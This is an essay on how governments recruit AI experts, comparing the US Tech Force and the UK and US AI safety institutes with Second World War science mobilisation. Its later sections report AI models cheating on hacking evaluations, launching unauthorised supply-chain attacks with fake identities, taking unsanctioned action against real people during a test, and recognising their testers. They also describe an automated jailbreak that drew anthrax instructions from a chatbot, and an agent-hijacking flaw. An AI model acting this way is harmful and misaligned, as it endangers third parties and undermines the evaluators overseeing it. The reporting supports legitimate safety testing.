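The 500 Tech Force recruits equal less than 3% of the technology employees who left the federal government in 2025. Max Stier, head of the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that supports the federal workforce, said the programme overlapped significantly with work the US Digital Service had done before the administration "disbanded it", according to The American Bazaar. Cynthia Brown of the watchdog group CREW asked why the government was replacing a workforce it already had.

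Some of the lost recruits were the kind of people OPM now wants. CyberCorps pays for students' cybersecurity training in return for government service. Many participants said in 2025 that agencies had withdrawn their job offers, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center* (2026). Kupor's June 2026 memo listed 549 CyberCorps candidates whom agencies could hire without a competition.

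OPM has also gone back to methods the Biden administration used, such as advertising one job for several agencies (Newhouse 2026, *After year of pushing employees out, OPM embraces familiar recruiting playbook*). That is a criticism of the cuts more than of the Tech Force, since abandoning methods that worked would have been worse.

Kupor replies that the government is changing whom it employs, not just cutting and rehiring. He says the Tech Force is larger than earlier programmes and puts people directly into agencies, whereas the Digital Service worked project by project. His main argument is about age. About 7% of federal employees are under 30, compared with 22% of other workers, and 44% are over 50.

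The age gap existed before the Trump administration, but the cuts widened it. Federal News Network reported that the share of federal employees under 30 fell from 8.9% to 7.9% in a year. The Tech Force is too small to close the gap. If it hired 1,000 people a year for two years each, it would never have more than 2,000 at once, or about 0.1% of the federal workforce. It could do more if many stayed, but Kupor expects many to move to private companies.

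### Whose interests do the recruits serve?

Rob Shriver, who ran OPM at the end of the Biden administration, said his first concern was how the programme would prevent conflicts of interest. Michael Fallings, an employment lawyer, asked whether someone employed by both a technology company and the government would be more loyal to the company. The government has allowed such people to keep earning shares they were awarded before they joined, which also gives them a financial interest in the company.

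Kupor does not deny the risk, but he argued that government often rejects an idea because of a small risk without considering the benefits (Rogelberg 2026, *The Trump administration is blurring the public and private sector workforce*). He promised safeguards, such as not letting recruits from companies make procurement decisions.

Even with that safeguard, engineers could influence a contract without having a say in who wins it. For example, an engineer on leave from Oracle, which sells databases, could help the Treasury plan a new one and write technical requirements that suit Oracle's product. A strict ethics official would keep the engineer out of the planning too, but the Treasury would then lose much of the expertise it had borrowed. Recruits who own no shares can face a milder conflict of interest if they hope a partner company will hire them in two years.

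Kupor's finances have added to the criticism. CREW reported that in June 2026 he disclosed selling between $1.7 million and $3.5 million of shares in Robinhood, a trading app that was one of the original partners. In August, CREW asked OPM's internal watchdog to investigate. The sales show that Kupor owned shares in a company he was promoting as a partner, but they don't show that he chose it for that reason or that the partnership raised their value.

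### Proposals to improve it

LawAI's proposals deal mostly with delay and with what happens after two years. LawAI suggested that agencies use interim security clearances, which let people start work before the full check is finished. It also suggested that Congress set aside money for the programme, because agencies currently have to pay the salaries from their existing budgets and may not be able to afford all the engineers they want. Another proposal was to match candidates with agencies the way American hospitals match new doctors, so that less famous agencies would not lose every good candidate to the Treasury or NASA.

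To keep more recruits, LawAI wants the president to let those who finish the program apply for permanent federal jobs without competing against the public, ideally for three years afterward. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have a similar right. Under this change, an engineer could spend a year at a company and return without starting the hiring process again. This seems the most useful of the proposals because it costs little and would help with the ageing workforce that Kupor complains about.

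Serving in a reserve would take less of each technologist's time. In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended a civilian reserve whose members would keep their private jobs and work for the government at least 38 days a year. This could attract senior people who would never take two years' leave. But it would take about six reservists to do the work of one full-time employee, and they could hardly run a research project in a few weeks a year.

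Reservists would also still draw a salary from their companies, which makes the conflict of interest worse than in the Tech Force. The government can already hire part-time experts as special government employees, so the main advantage of a reserve would be having people screened and cleared before an emergency. That would be valuable if, for example, officials discovered that a new model could break into government networks and needed extra experts within days.

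## How does this hiring compare with the wartime mobilization of scientists?

In the Second World War, the British and American governments recruited scientists far faster and in larger numbers than they have recruited AI researchers since 2023. People who want a bigger public effort on AI often cite the Manhattan Project. But the United States paid universities and companies to employ most of its wartime scientists instead of hiring them directly, which avoided many of the problems with pay and appointments that the AI institutes have had.

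### Contracts instead of government jobs

In June 1940, as German armies crossed France, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Franklin Roosevelt to set up a committee that would apply civilian science to weapons. A year later, it became part of a larger agency, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). The committee started with only its eight members and decided almost at once to contract out research rather than do it itself (Gross and Sampat 2022, *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*).

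Few outstanding scientists joined the federal government in peacetime because industry and universities offered better pay and more freedom, according to OSRD's official history, *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968). Wartime contracts let the government use these scientists where they already worked. *Scientific Communication and National Security* (National Academies, 1982) calls the choice of universities for major war projects "revolutionary" because no earlier American government had done this.

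OSRD spent over $536 million (more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars) on research and development through over 2,500 contracts. Universities and other non-profits received more than $330 million, about three-fifths of the total. Yet OSRD itself never had more than 850 full-time paid employees.

A typical contract for weapons research worked like this:

1. OSRD's scientists worked with military officers to identify a problem and draft a proposal.
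2. They looked for a suitable contractor in a survey of university laboratories, which they nicknamed "the Bible".
3. A committee reviewed the proposal, sometimes within a week, and Bush made the final decision.
4. OSRD sent a letter of intent so that work could begin before anyone signed the contract.
5. The contract ran for a short period, such as six months, and OSRD usually extended it if the work went well.

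At a meeting in October 1940, the chemist Linus Pauling heard that the Navy needed a portable instrument to measure oxygen in breathing equipment. After several days of thought, he devised one that used oxygen's unusual response to magnets. The forerunner of the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) then signed a contract with the California Institute of Technology, where Pauling worked, so he did not have to apply for a federal job or leave the university.

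### How the big laboratories found their staff

Some problems needed hundreds of people in one place. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened its Radiation Laboratory in November 1940 to develop radar, several months before it had a final contract. It began with about 20 scientists and grew to nearly 4,000 people. By 1945, its staff came from 69 academic institutions, according to Baxter. Its director was from the University of Rochester, and only one MIT professor sat on the steering committee at the end of the war.

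The laboratory nearly ran out of money in July 1941, when Congress was late passing its annual spending bills. MIT's trustees agreed to guarantee half a million dollars for key staff salaries, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. promised to guarantee another half million. They could do this because the scientists worked for MIT. A donor could not legally do the same for the US institute's employees today.

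The government also tried to list everyone with useful skills. In the summer of 1940 it had realised that it had no organised record of them, according to *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a Brazilian article about the resulting National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. The roster's staff sent out questionnaires and put the answers on punch cards. In a letter of January 1941, reproduced by the auction house Swann Galleries, Roosevelt praised this "practical" approach. But OSRD's leaders found their first senior colleagues largely among people they already knew, whose ability they could judge better than they could from a punch card.

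Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb, also relied on personal recruitment. Its director, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, toured universities in early 1943 and persuaded colleagues to come. The University of California ran the laboratory under a government contract. The best recruits could bargain over how the government would employ them. General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge of the Manhattan Project, wanted the scientists to become army officers, but Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, two physicists at the Radiation Laboratory, objected. Bacher joined on the condition that his acceptance would become his resignation if the laboratory turned military, and Rabi only advised part-time. The scientists remained civilians.

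### Britain's register and its codebreakers

Britain started planning earlier. Before the war, the Ministry of Labour began a Central Register of people with scientific, technical and professional qualifications, with help from the Royal Society, universities and professional bodies. Departments that needed a chemist or an engineer could ask the ministry for names. C. P. Snow, a novelist who had been a scientist at Cambridge, helped direct scientists to war work. The register was most useful for filling many jobs whose requirements an employer could state on a form.

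The codebreaking service at Bletchley Park, a country house north of London, needed rarer abilities and recruited its first academics through friends and college connections. Its head, Alastair Denniston, drew up an emergency list of what he called "men of the professor type", and the Treasury agreed to pay them £600 a year. This was generous for a young mathematician. Alan Turing's 1935 Cambridge fellowship paid £300 a year plus board and lodging.

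Turing reported for duty at Bletchley Park the day after Britain declared war. Gordon Welchman, another Cambridge mathematician, brought in former students and friends, including the chess player Stuart Milner-Barry. Recruiting through personal contacts was quick and found some brilliant people, but it favoured those who had been to the right colleges, and it would break today's British rules on fair and open competition. Bletchley later widened its recruitment as it grew from about 200 people in 1939 to about 9,000 in early 1945, roughly three-quarters of them women. Most did clerical work or operated machines.

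Bletchley also had staffing disputes. In October 1941, Turing, Welchman, Milner-Barry and Hugh Alexander wrote directly to Winston Churchill because they could not get enough clerks and machine operators through normal channels. Churchill told his staff to give them all they wanted "on extreme priority". Geoffrey Irving or Jade Leung could also have taken a complaint to Downing Street, but a modern prime minister could not as easily set aside the Treasury's rules or move workers from other employers.

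### Scale and speed

| | Second World War | Since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a leading team | Nearly 4,000 at the Radiation Laboratory | About 250 at the UK institute |
| Usual employer of researchers | In the US, universities and companies under contract; in Britain, often the state | The government |
| Pay | Often close to previous salary | Often far below a frontier lab's |
| Equipment | The state paid for the largest projects | Companies own the leading models and most of the computers |
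| Main alternative for recruits | A peacetime job or military service | A job at a lab, non-profit or university |
| Secrecy | Nearly all weapons research was secret | Britain publishes some research; the US publishes less than it did |
| How the work ended | Victory | Contracts expire, people leave or governments change course |

The British Taskforce started about as quickly as its wartime predecessors. Bush's committee formally began on 27 June 1940 and approved contracts with 19 institutions nine weeks later. The Taskforce took 11 weeks to assemble its first team of researchers. The wartime laboratories then grew much faster. The Radiation Laboratory added about 70 people a month between November 1940 and the end of the war, while the UK institute was adding about two researchers a month in early 2024.

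Money explains much of the gap. OSRD's annual spending rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million in two years, according to Gross and Sampat. Baxter wrote that money was "never a limiting factor" but scientists were in short supply, whereas the US institute has been short of both.

By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, OSRD's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists, as measured by a standard directory of scientists. No equivalent figure exists for AI, but the two institutes' technical staff would be a much smaller share of the field's leading researchers even if every one of them qualified, since a single frontier lab can employ thousands of people.

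The Manhattan Project was larger still, though most of its workers were not scientists. The US Army's *Manhattan District History* says the project's contractors employed 120,000 people at the peak, from labourers to Nobel prize winners. The National Academies estimate that 500,000 to 600,000 people worked on it at some point, which suggests that many left and had to be replaced. Comparing these totals with the AI institutes' staff numbers is misleading because the project had to build factories to produce uranium and plutonium, while a team that tests AI models needs researchers, computers and offices.

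### Pay without a sacrifice

OSRD wanted its contractors neither to profit nor to lose from war research, so it reimbursed universities for overhead as well as salaries and equipment. *NDRC Led by Conant Formulates Research*, a wartime Harvard Crimson article, called this a "no profit-no loss" basis. Los Alamos applied a similar idea to individual scientists, generally paying them what they had earned before, with academic salaries adjusted to cover 12 months. Some physicists there earned less than technicians hired at market wages.

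Other parts of the Manhattan Project were more generous with pay. The *Manhattan District History*, which does not cover Los Alamos, says that staff of its research contractors, mostly universities, probably received the largest raises of anyone in the district. The raises made up for the lost privileges of academic life and brought scientists' pay closer to what their colleagues in industry earned. Officials considered many salary demands excessive but accepted them because the project could not succeed without these scientists. The under secretary of war and Groves had to approve any salary over $9,000 a year, roughly $170,000 today.

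Many scientists accepted modest pay during the war, but few had to give up most of their income, so the popular picture of them ignoring money is only partly true. A researcher who leaves a lab job worth $815,000 a year in salary and shares for the maximum normal federal salary gives up more than three quarters of that income. OSRD did not have to ask professors for a comparable sacrifice, and companies kept paying their engineers who worked on its contracts.

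### Who owned the knowledge and the machines?

In 1940, many of the leading physicists and chemists were at universities, and scientists had published much of the basic research on nuclear fission and radio waves. Companies such as Bell Labs and General Electric also had excellent scientists, but industry would soon be busy making weapons. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) therefore began mainly with academics. It could offer them expensive equipment, large teams and problems they could not have worked on at their universities.

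In 1939, Roosevelt appointed Lyman Briggs to lead a committee on uranium. Briggs was director of the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of the US institute's parent agency, NIST. The bureau was no more ready for a crash programme than NIST was for frontier AI. According to NIST's *World War II Research*, Briggs told military intelligence in February 1940 that the bureau had "very few projects" for the War Department. After Roosevelt gave the uranium work a higher priority in late 1941, most of it went to teams at Columbia, Berkeley and Chicago. The government could pay for these scientists' research wherever they were, so it did not need to move them all into the bureau.

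Since 2023, frontier labs have had many of the leading researchers, the largest training runs and the models themselves. Physicists who joined the Radiation Laboratory usually got better equipment for radar research than their universities could provide, whereas AI researchers who leave a frontier lab give up the chance to train its next model. Most government recruits test models that companies have built, and they can do so only with the companies' cooperation.

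Ownership of inventions was also a problem in wartime. The government at first wanted the right to decide who would own any invention made under its contracts. Several companies refused to sign because they would be contributing years of their own know-how, and the government might then license the results to competitors. After long negotiations, OSRD let most companies keep the first right to patent their inventions, and the government received a free, irrevocable licence to use them for defence. The government kept stronger rights where it had paid for new laboratories, and eventually over atomic research.

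A government could seek a similar bargain over AI, in which a company would keep its model and receive a contract or access to public computers, and official testers would get a permanent right to examine new versions. This would make the UK institute's job offers more credible, because recruits would no longer have to worry that they might lose access to the most interesting models. But OSRD offered companies money for work they would not otherwise have done. The largest AI companies already have private investors and customers, so a contract would give the government less leverage unless it was very large.

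### Compulsion, purpose and secrecy

The United States drafted more than ten million men during World War II. A young physicist who did not do war research could be drafted, so a deferment was a valuable benefit of the job. *Technical Reports and Standards*, a Library of Congress guide, says officials granted thousands of deferments as experts joined OSRD's projects. The Manhattan Project also searched the army for people with technical training and had selected more than 3,600 by August 1945.

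Wartime workers could not always leave their jobs freely. The *Manhattan District History* explains that a worker who left while the employer still needed them could be refused a certificate and kept out of other work for 60 days. When the project ran short of machinists and toolmakers, the War Manpower Commission made other employers release theirs, including employers doing urgent war work. No British or American official has such powers over an engineer at OpenAI in peacetime.

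Many of the most senior scientists were too old to worry much about the draft, so compulsion explains less about why they joined. They volunteered because they feared a German victory and had friends and relatives in the fighting. James Conant, the Harvard president who helped lead OSRD, later wrote that people outdo themselves under those conditions. But the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept it from telling most workers why their jobs mattered, which made it harder to persuade them to stay.

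AI researchers agree less about the threat than wartime scientists did. Some fear Chinese models, some fear that companies will lose control of their own systems, and some think both groups exaggerate. The dispute at NIST over Paul Christiano was partly about which dangers were worth measuring. A government can appeal to a sense of mission, as the British Taskforce did, but this works only on people who share its view of the problem.

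Secrecy was much stricter during the war. Everyone at OSRD's research committee had to pass a background check and take an oath before starting work, and staff could see only the secrets they needed for their jobs. After the Army took over the atomic contracts in May 1943, only three people at the committee, including Bush and Conant, had clearance for the project. Scientists accepted this for a few years because their rivals' papers were secret too. An AI researcher who spends four years on classified tests today then has to compete for jobs with people who kept publishing.

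### Going home

Bush designed OSRD to close. According to the National Academies, the military knew that OSRD would end automatically with the war and wanted to keep the best scientists involved. In April 1944, the heads of the War and Navy departments called 40 senior military personnel together to discuss how to do that. The Radiation Laboratory shut at the end of 1945, and most of its academics went back to universities. When OSRD closed, Time reported that the Army and Navy had become the universities' "new paymaster", with Navy contracts worth $600,000 at MIT and $350,000 at Chicago.

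Most of Bletchley's recruits also left, though the organisation survived and became GCHQ. Those who left could not tell future employers what they had done, because the government kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s.

Scientists who joined the Radiation Laboratory in 1941 did not know when the war would end, but they knew their jobs would end with it and that they could probably return to a university. Many AI recruits have a fixed end date, but their work has no natural end because companies keep releasing new models. Temporary mobilisation is therefore poorly suited to a testing institute, though it suits an agency that can close once it has solved an urgent problem.

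Bush (1945) warned in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, his report on science after the war, that the country must "proceed with caution" in carrying wartime methods into peacetime. He also wrote that federal rules on recruiting, grading and paying scientists put the government at a severe disadvantage against industry and universities, a complaint that Scott Kupor or Ian Hogarth could have made about hiring AI experts.

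### "General Groves energy" and the Genesis Mission

In the Frontier AI Taskforce's first progress report, published in September 2023, Hogarth credited the taskforce's director, Ollie Ilott, with "'General Groves' energy", comparing him with the head of the Manhattan Project. The comparison made some sense because Ilott was an official rather than a scientist. Groves was not a nuclear physicist either, and his job was to get the physicists the people, buildings and materials they needed. Ilott similarly knew how to get things done in a government that Hogarth was still learning to understand.

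Groves had the country's top priority for labour, could approve exceptional salaries and directed companies that were building entire towns, while Ilott had to work within the Treasury's ordinary spending rules. The remark works as praise for a determined administrator, but it is a poor guide to what the Taskforce could do. The Taskforce's advisory board was closer to the wartime model. It put AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio alongside the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser, much as OSRD had put scientists and officers on the same committees.

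In November 2025, Trump ordered the Energy Department to start the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and the national laboratories' supercomputers to speed up scientific research. The government compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's, according to 虎嗅网's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site. Officials also called it the largest effort of its kind since the Apollo programme. But Beaumont (2025), in *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs*, an Associated Press story, pointed out that the administration had already cut billions of dollars from research and that thousands of scientists had lost jobs or funding. Roosevelt had increased funding for war research without first dismissing scientists.

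By July 2026, federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to 278 projects under the mission, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). Universities led 168 of the projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profits four. The mission looks more like OSRD than the Manhattan Project because it pays many institutions to work on many problems, from nuclear energy to new materials. Most of the researchers can stay with their current employers.

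The Genesis Mission differs from both in that it mainly pays scientists to use AI in their own fields. It does not move the leading AI researchers into public service or give the government a frontier model of its own, and some of the computing power will come from companies. A chemist who learns to run experiments with AI may make important discoveries, but won't necessarily be able to tell whether OpenAI's next model is safe to release. Even if the mission spends its money well, the US institute could still be short of testers.

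### Should governments try a Manhattan Project for AI?

In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This went further than the Genesis Mission later did. A few months after the recommendation, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*).

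One argument for such a project is security. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined foreign state from stealing a model. Another is that military competition will force the state to start one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the national security agencies would take over AI research and the main data centres as models became more powerful. A single project could also combine the researchers and computers of rival labs and let officials decide when a model was too dangerous to release.

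Critics object both to the race and to the comparison. The physicist Tegmark (2024), in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calls an AGI race "a suicide race" because nobody knows how to control such a system. Common Dreams' *No, We Don’t Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* objects to subjecting science to state secrecy and national rivalry. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts Aschenbrenner's premises about rapid progress and its military importance but disputes that a state takeover must follow. This objection is reasonable, because the military already buys many important technologies from companies it does not own.

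The comparison is also weak because the Manhattan Project had one technical goal and one customer. Gross and Sampat make this point about using the project as a model for climate research, and it applies to AI too. A test could show whether an atomic bomb worked, and only the armed forces wanted one. Hospitals, banks, schools and armies use AI for different purposes, and companies can release a model to millions of people at once. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, Martin and Halina accept only one of the six comparisons they consider.

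Still, organisation can matter a great deal in an emergency. Germany had excellent scientists but expected a short war, so it left most academics out of weapons research and drafted thousands of scientists. It released several thousand of them in 1943, which Baxter judged too late to make much difference. Baxter was writing OSRD's own history and had reason to flatter its methods, but Germany's failure is still a good argument for deciding who would work on a crisis before it happens. Ord (2022) also gives examples of countries that failed to meet the scientific, engineering or political requirements for a bomb.

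A government that wanted a Manhattan Project for AI would probably not need to hire thousands of researchers. Groves relied on companies such as DuPont and let them largely follow their normal pay policies, within wartime limits. A government today could give contracts to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and their staff could stay on the companies' payrolls and keep their shares. Many of these people would need security clearance, so foreign researchers might have to leave or move to less secret work. Others might resign because they object to military projects, as Bacher threatened to do. The Army might have a large role, as CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* discusses, but much of it would involve land, data centres and power supplies rather than research.

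In a national AI project, the government would need its own experts even more than it does now. If the same officials paid for a model and judged its safety, they would have a reason to overlook bad results. OSRD's leaders faced a similar problem when they disagreed about whether to expand fission research, and they sought advice from a committee of physicists who were not deeply involved in it. A national AI project would similarly need testers who had the power to see everything and whose careers did not depend on the project's success.

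A broader programme like OSRD would change recruitment less. The government could pay universities and non-profits to study how to test and control AI, give them computers, and hire a small technical staff to choose the projects. Professors could contribute while keeping their jobs, and a British programme could use foreign researchers more easily than a secret laboratory could. The UK institute's Alignment Project is a small example of this approach. But universities can't learn how frontier models work through funding alone, so the labs would still need to share their models.

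Congress or Parliament could afford to offer many more people something close to their current pay. At $815,000 a year each, 1,000 researchers would cost about $4.1 billion over five years, less than half of what OSRD spent, adjusted to 2022 dollars. By contrast, 100 researchers at that rate would use nearly all of the UK institute's present budget. Before funding a larger effort, legislators would have to decide that AI was an emergency on the scale of the one Roosevelt faced in 1940.

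## What have the two institutes produced with the people they hired?

The UK institute has about six times as much money as the US institute and has published far more research. Its staff test unreleased models and write software that other evaluators use. In December 2026 they reported that two OpenAI models had broken into their hardest simulated company network. The US institute has mainly published assessments of Chinese models. It is harder to show that either institute has made frontier AI safer, because companies rarely say which tests led them to change a model.

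### Money and staff

The US institute's allocation was $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress had provided the same amount in each of the two previous years. A loan from a federal technology fund brings the 2026 total to about $15 million, roughly a sixth of the UK institute's £66 million.

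| | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million (about $88 million) | About $15 million, including the loan |
| All staff | About 250 | Probably 30 to 40 |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | Probably about 30 |
| Spending per technical employee | Up to $880,000 | About $500,000 |

The American staff numbers are estimates, at the low end of the range that Transformer's comparison with Britain allows. Staff costs also support a low figure. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, estimates that a technical employee with a salary of $195,200 costs the US institute about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the institute spent nothing on computing power or contractors.

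The UK institute's budget also pays for about 150 other staff and for grants to outside researchers, so British researchers do not necessarily cost more than American ones. The budget comes to about $350,000 for each of the institute's 250 employees, the same as IFP's estimate for the Americans.

IFP thinks the US institute would need $84 million a year to carry out all its tasks under Trump's AI Action Plan, or $26 million for a basic version. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the bill to establish the institute in law, told a House hearing that it really needed closer to $100 million, five times what the bill provides. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, agreed that the institute could use more money, partly to recruit talented people for temporary government service.

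### What each has published

The UK institute, AISI, published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026, most of them on research. Its most widely useful product is probably Inspect, free software for testing models, released in April 2024. Inspect gives a model prompts and tools, runs it through long tasks and can use another model to score the answers. METR has been moving from its own software to Inspect.

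The AI Security Institute says its Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, drew on two years of research on more than 30 models. The report found that models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. They could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from under 5%. A company could have measured its own models this way, but the institute could compare several companies' models on the same tests.

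Some of the report's findings soon went out of date. When it came out, the government said that no model had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour in the institute's tests. By July 2026, the institute had found models cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. In September, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks without permission in 29.2% of simulations, tampering with software that other people rely on. The model created fake identities and added malicious code to simulated open-source projects (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

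The institute has also had a serious accident. By late September it had disclosed that AI agents in a routine hacking test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. In October, it examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack during the incident, and described new security measures for its tests. Its engineers had some warning that their test environment was imperfect, because they had reported in April that an agent inside it could identify the institute by name and work out who one of its human operators was.

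The US institute has published less. In late 2024, it worked with the British institute to test an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Its 2026 work includes assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and agreements with the non-profit OpenMined and the General Services Administration, according to NIST. The British institute tested the same two models and found that they could hack as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier.

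*Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described the June order that stopped most American reports. In July, the UK institute published an assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, done jointly with the American institute, so outsiders could still read some of the Americans' work on a British website.

### Breaking into a simulated company

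A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI models can practise attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) reports that the UK institute at first adapted public hacking puzzles. These were too simple to test advanced models and gave little idea of how defenders might spot an attack, so the institute began building its own networks, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and defensive tools.

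One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. A skilled human hacker would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, but failed on Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial equipment. The AI Security Institute cautioned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network. A newer version of the model later completed both ranges.

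The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. The designers planted no weaknesses in the hardest one, Zero Energy, whereas in The Last Ones they had planted a chain of them for the model to find. They considered how attackers might get in and put the design through a security review, as a careful company would. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra completed 12 runs, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

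Because the testers hadn't planted a route, they had to work out how each model got in, and whether it had exploited a realistic weakness or a mistake in the simulation. The institute did find a setup error that gave the models extra access at the start. The models also ran without their usual safeguards against hacking and faced no active defenders. The test is good evidence that the models can break into a fairly secure network that nobody is watching, but it doesn't show that an ordinary ChatGPT user could do the same.

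This work requires people who can build and defend a corporate network, people who can attack one, and engineers who can run AI agents through long tasks. Most of them do not need to have trained a frontier model, so the institute can recruit for it from security companies and intelligence agencies as well as from frontier labs.

### Getting past a chatbot's safeguards

The institute's red team needs more machine-learning expertise. In May 2026, The New York Times described four of the institute's experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them instructions. The red team had also gotten hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in only about six hours.

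In February, the institute published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks (general ways around a model's safety rules) in the best-defended systems. This is original research of the kind that frontier labs also pay for. The team also needs someone who knows enough biology to judge whether a chatbot's answers would actually help a terrorist.

### Did the tests change anything?

If in-house staff matter, there should be examples of companies fixing flaws or officials changing decisions because of them, or of work that no contractor could have done.

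In the clearest public example of a fix, OpenAI said in September 2025 that the US institute's testers had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. An attacker who combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent could have controlled the session and impersonated the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had already released the product, but said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

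These examples are fairly convincing because OpenAI had to admit to flaws in its own product. But the company chose which flaws to disclose, and outsiders cannot tell how many reports it ignored.

The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* makes the broader claim that the institute is helping companies fix vulnerabilities before their systems are widely used. This is harder to check because it names no model or flaw. It also says that the time the red team needed to find a universal jailbreak rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The institute may have contributed to this improvement, but the companies' own teams and other outside testers were also working on the problem.

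The evidence that this testing influenced decisions is mixed. After the Zero Energy test, the National Cyber Security Centre quickly said that organisations must reassess their resilience now, although it might have given similar advice based on the companies' own tests. Before Astra's release, OpenAI had already said that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", a higher level of cyber risk than it had assigned to earlier models. The British result supported that rating but did not prompt it. Officials still benefited, because they no longer had to rely on OpenAI's own assessment.

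The UK institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model. The American response was less impressive. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up a task force, financial officials called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting, and the agency that protects critical infrastructure still had no access to the model weeks later. By then, the government had employed model testers for about two years. Either the testers had not given enough warning or officials had not acted on it. IFP blames a lack of resources, which suits its case for a bigger budget, but a staff of about 30 could hardly have prepared the whole government.

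The American institute's work may become harder to judge. The Trump administration refused to release key documents about its voluntary testing framework, despite a September agreement with the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Could outside evaluators do the work instead?

Private evaluators can already do much of the testing of models' hacking ability. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. These tests and Zero Energy both showed a large jump in ability from Sol to Astra.

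METR, Apollo Research and others now work inside frontier labs under agreements with the companies. There, an evaluator can see how a company uses a model before releasing it, and can question the engineers who built its safeguards. The UK institute does not see companies' training methods. A company might share these more readily with a small non-profit bound by contract than with a government that could later regulate it. Non-profits can also pay more than either institute, and a change of government does not affect whether they may publish.

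The UK institute's staff have done some similar work, testing the systems that frontier labs use to monitor their own models. But its staff with security clearance can also check a model's answers against state secrets and directly warn officials who can act. A contractor with clearance could do part of this, but officials would still need their own experts to judge the contractor's work.

Outside evaluators also have a reason to be tactful, because a lab can decline to renew an agreement. Government testers face some of the same pressure, since labs give them access voluntarily. Companies promised the UK institute access before it had a research team. In a House of Lords debate, *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*, a minister said the institute had early access because developers respected it. Respect cannot explain the original promise, but it may help explain why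 the institute received Mythos for testing.

Governments could sensibly leave more routine testing to private evaluators. Government staff could then concentrate on tests that involve state secrets, on shared tools such as Inspect, and on checking the evaluators' methods. This might not require many more people, but the staff would have to be skilled enough to find mistakes in METR's or Irregular's work.
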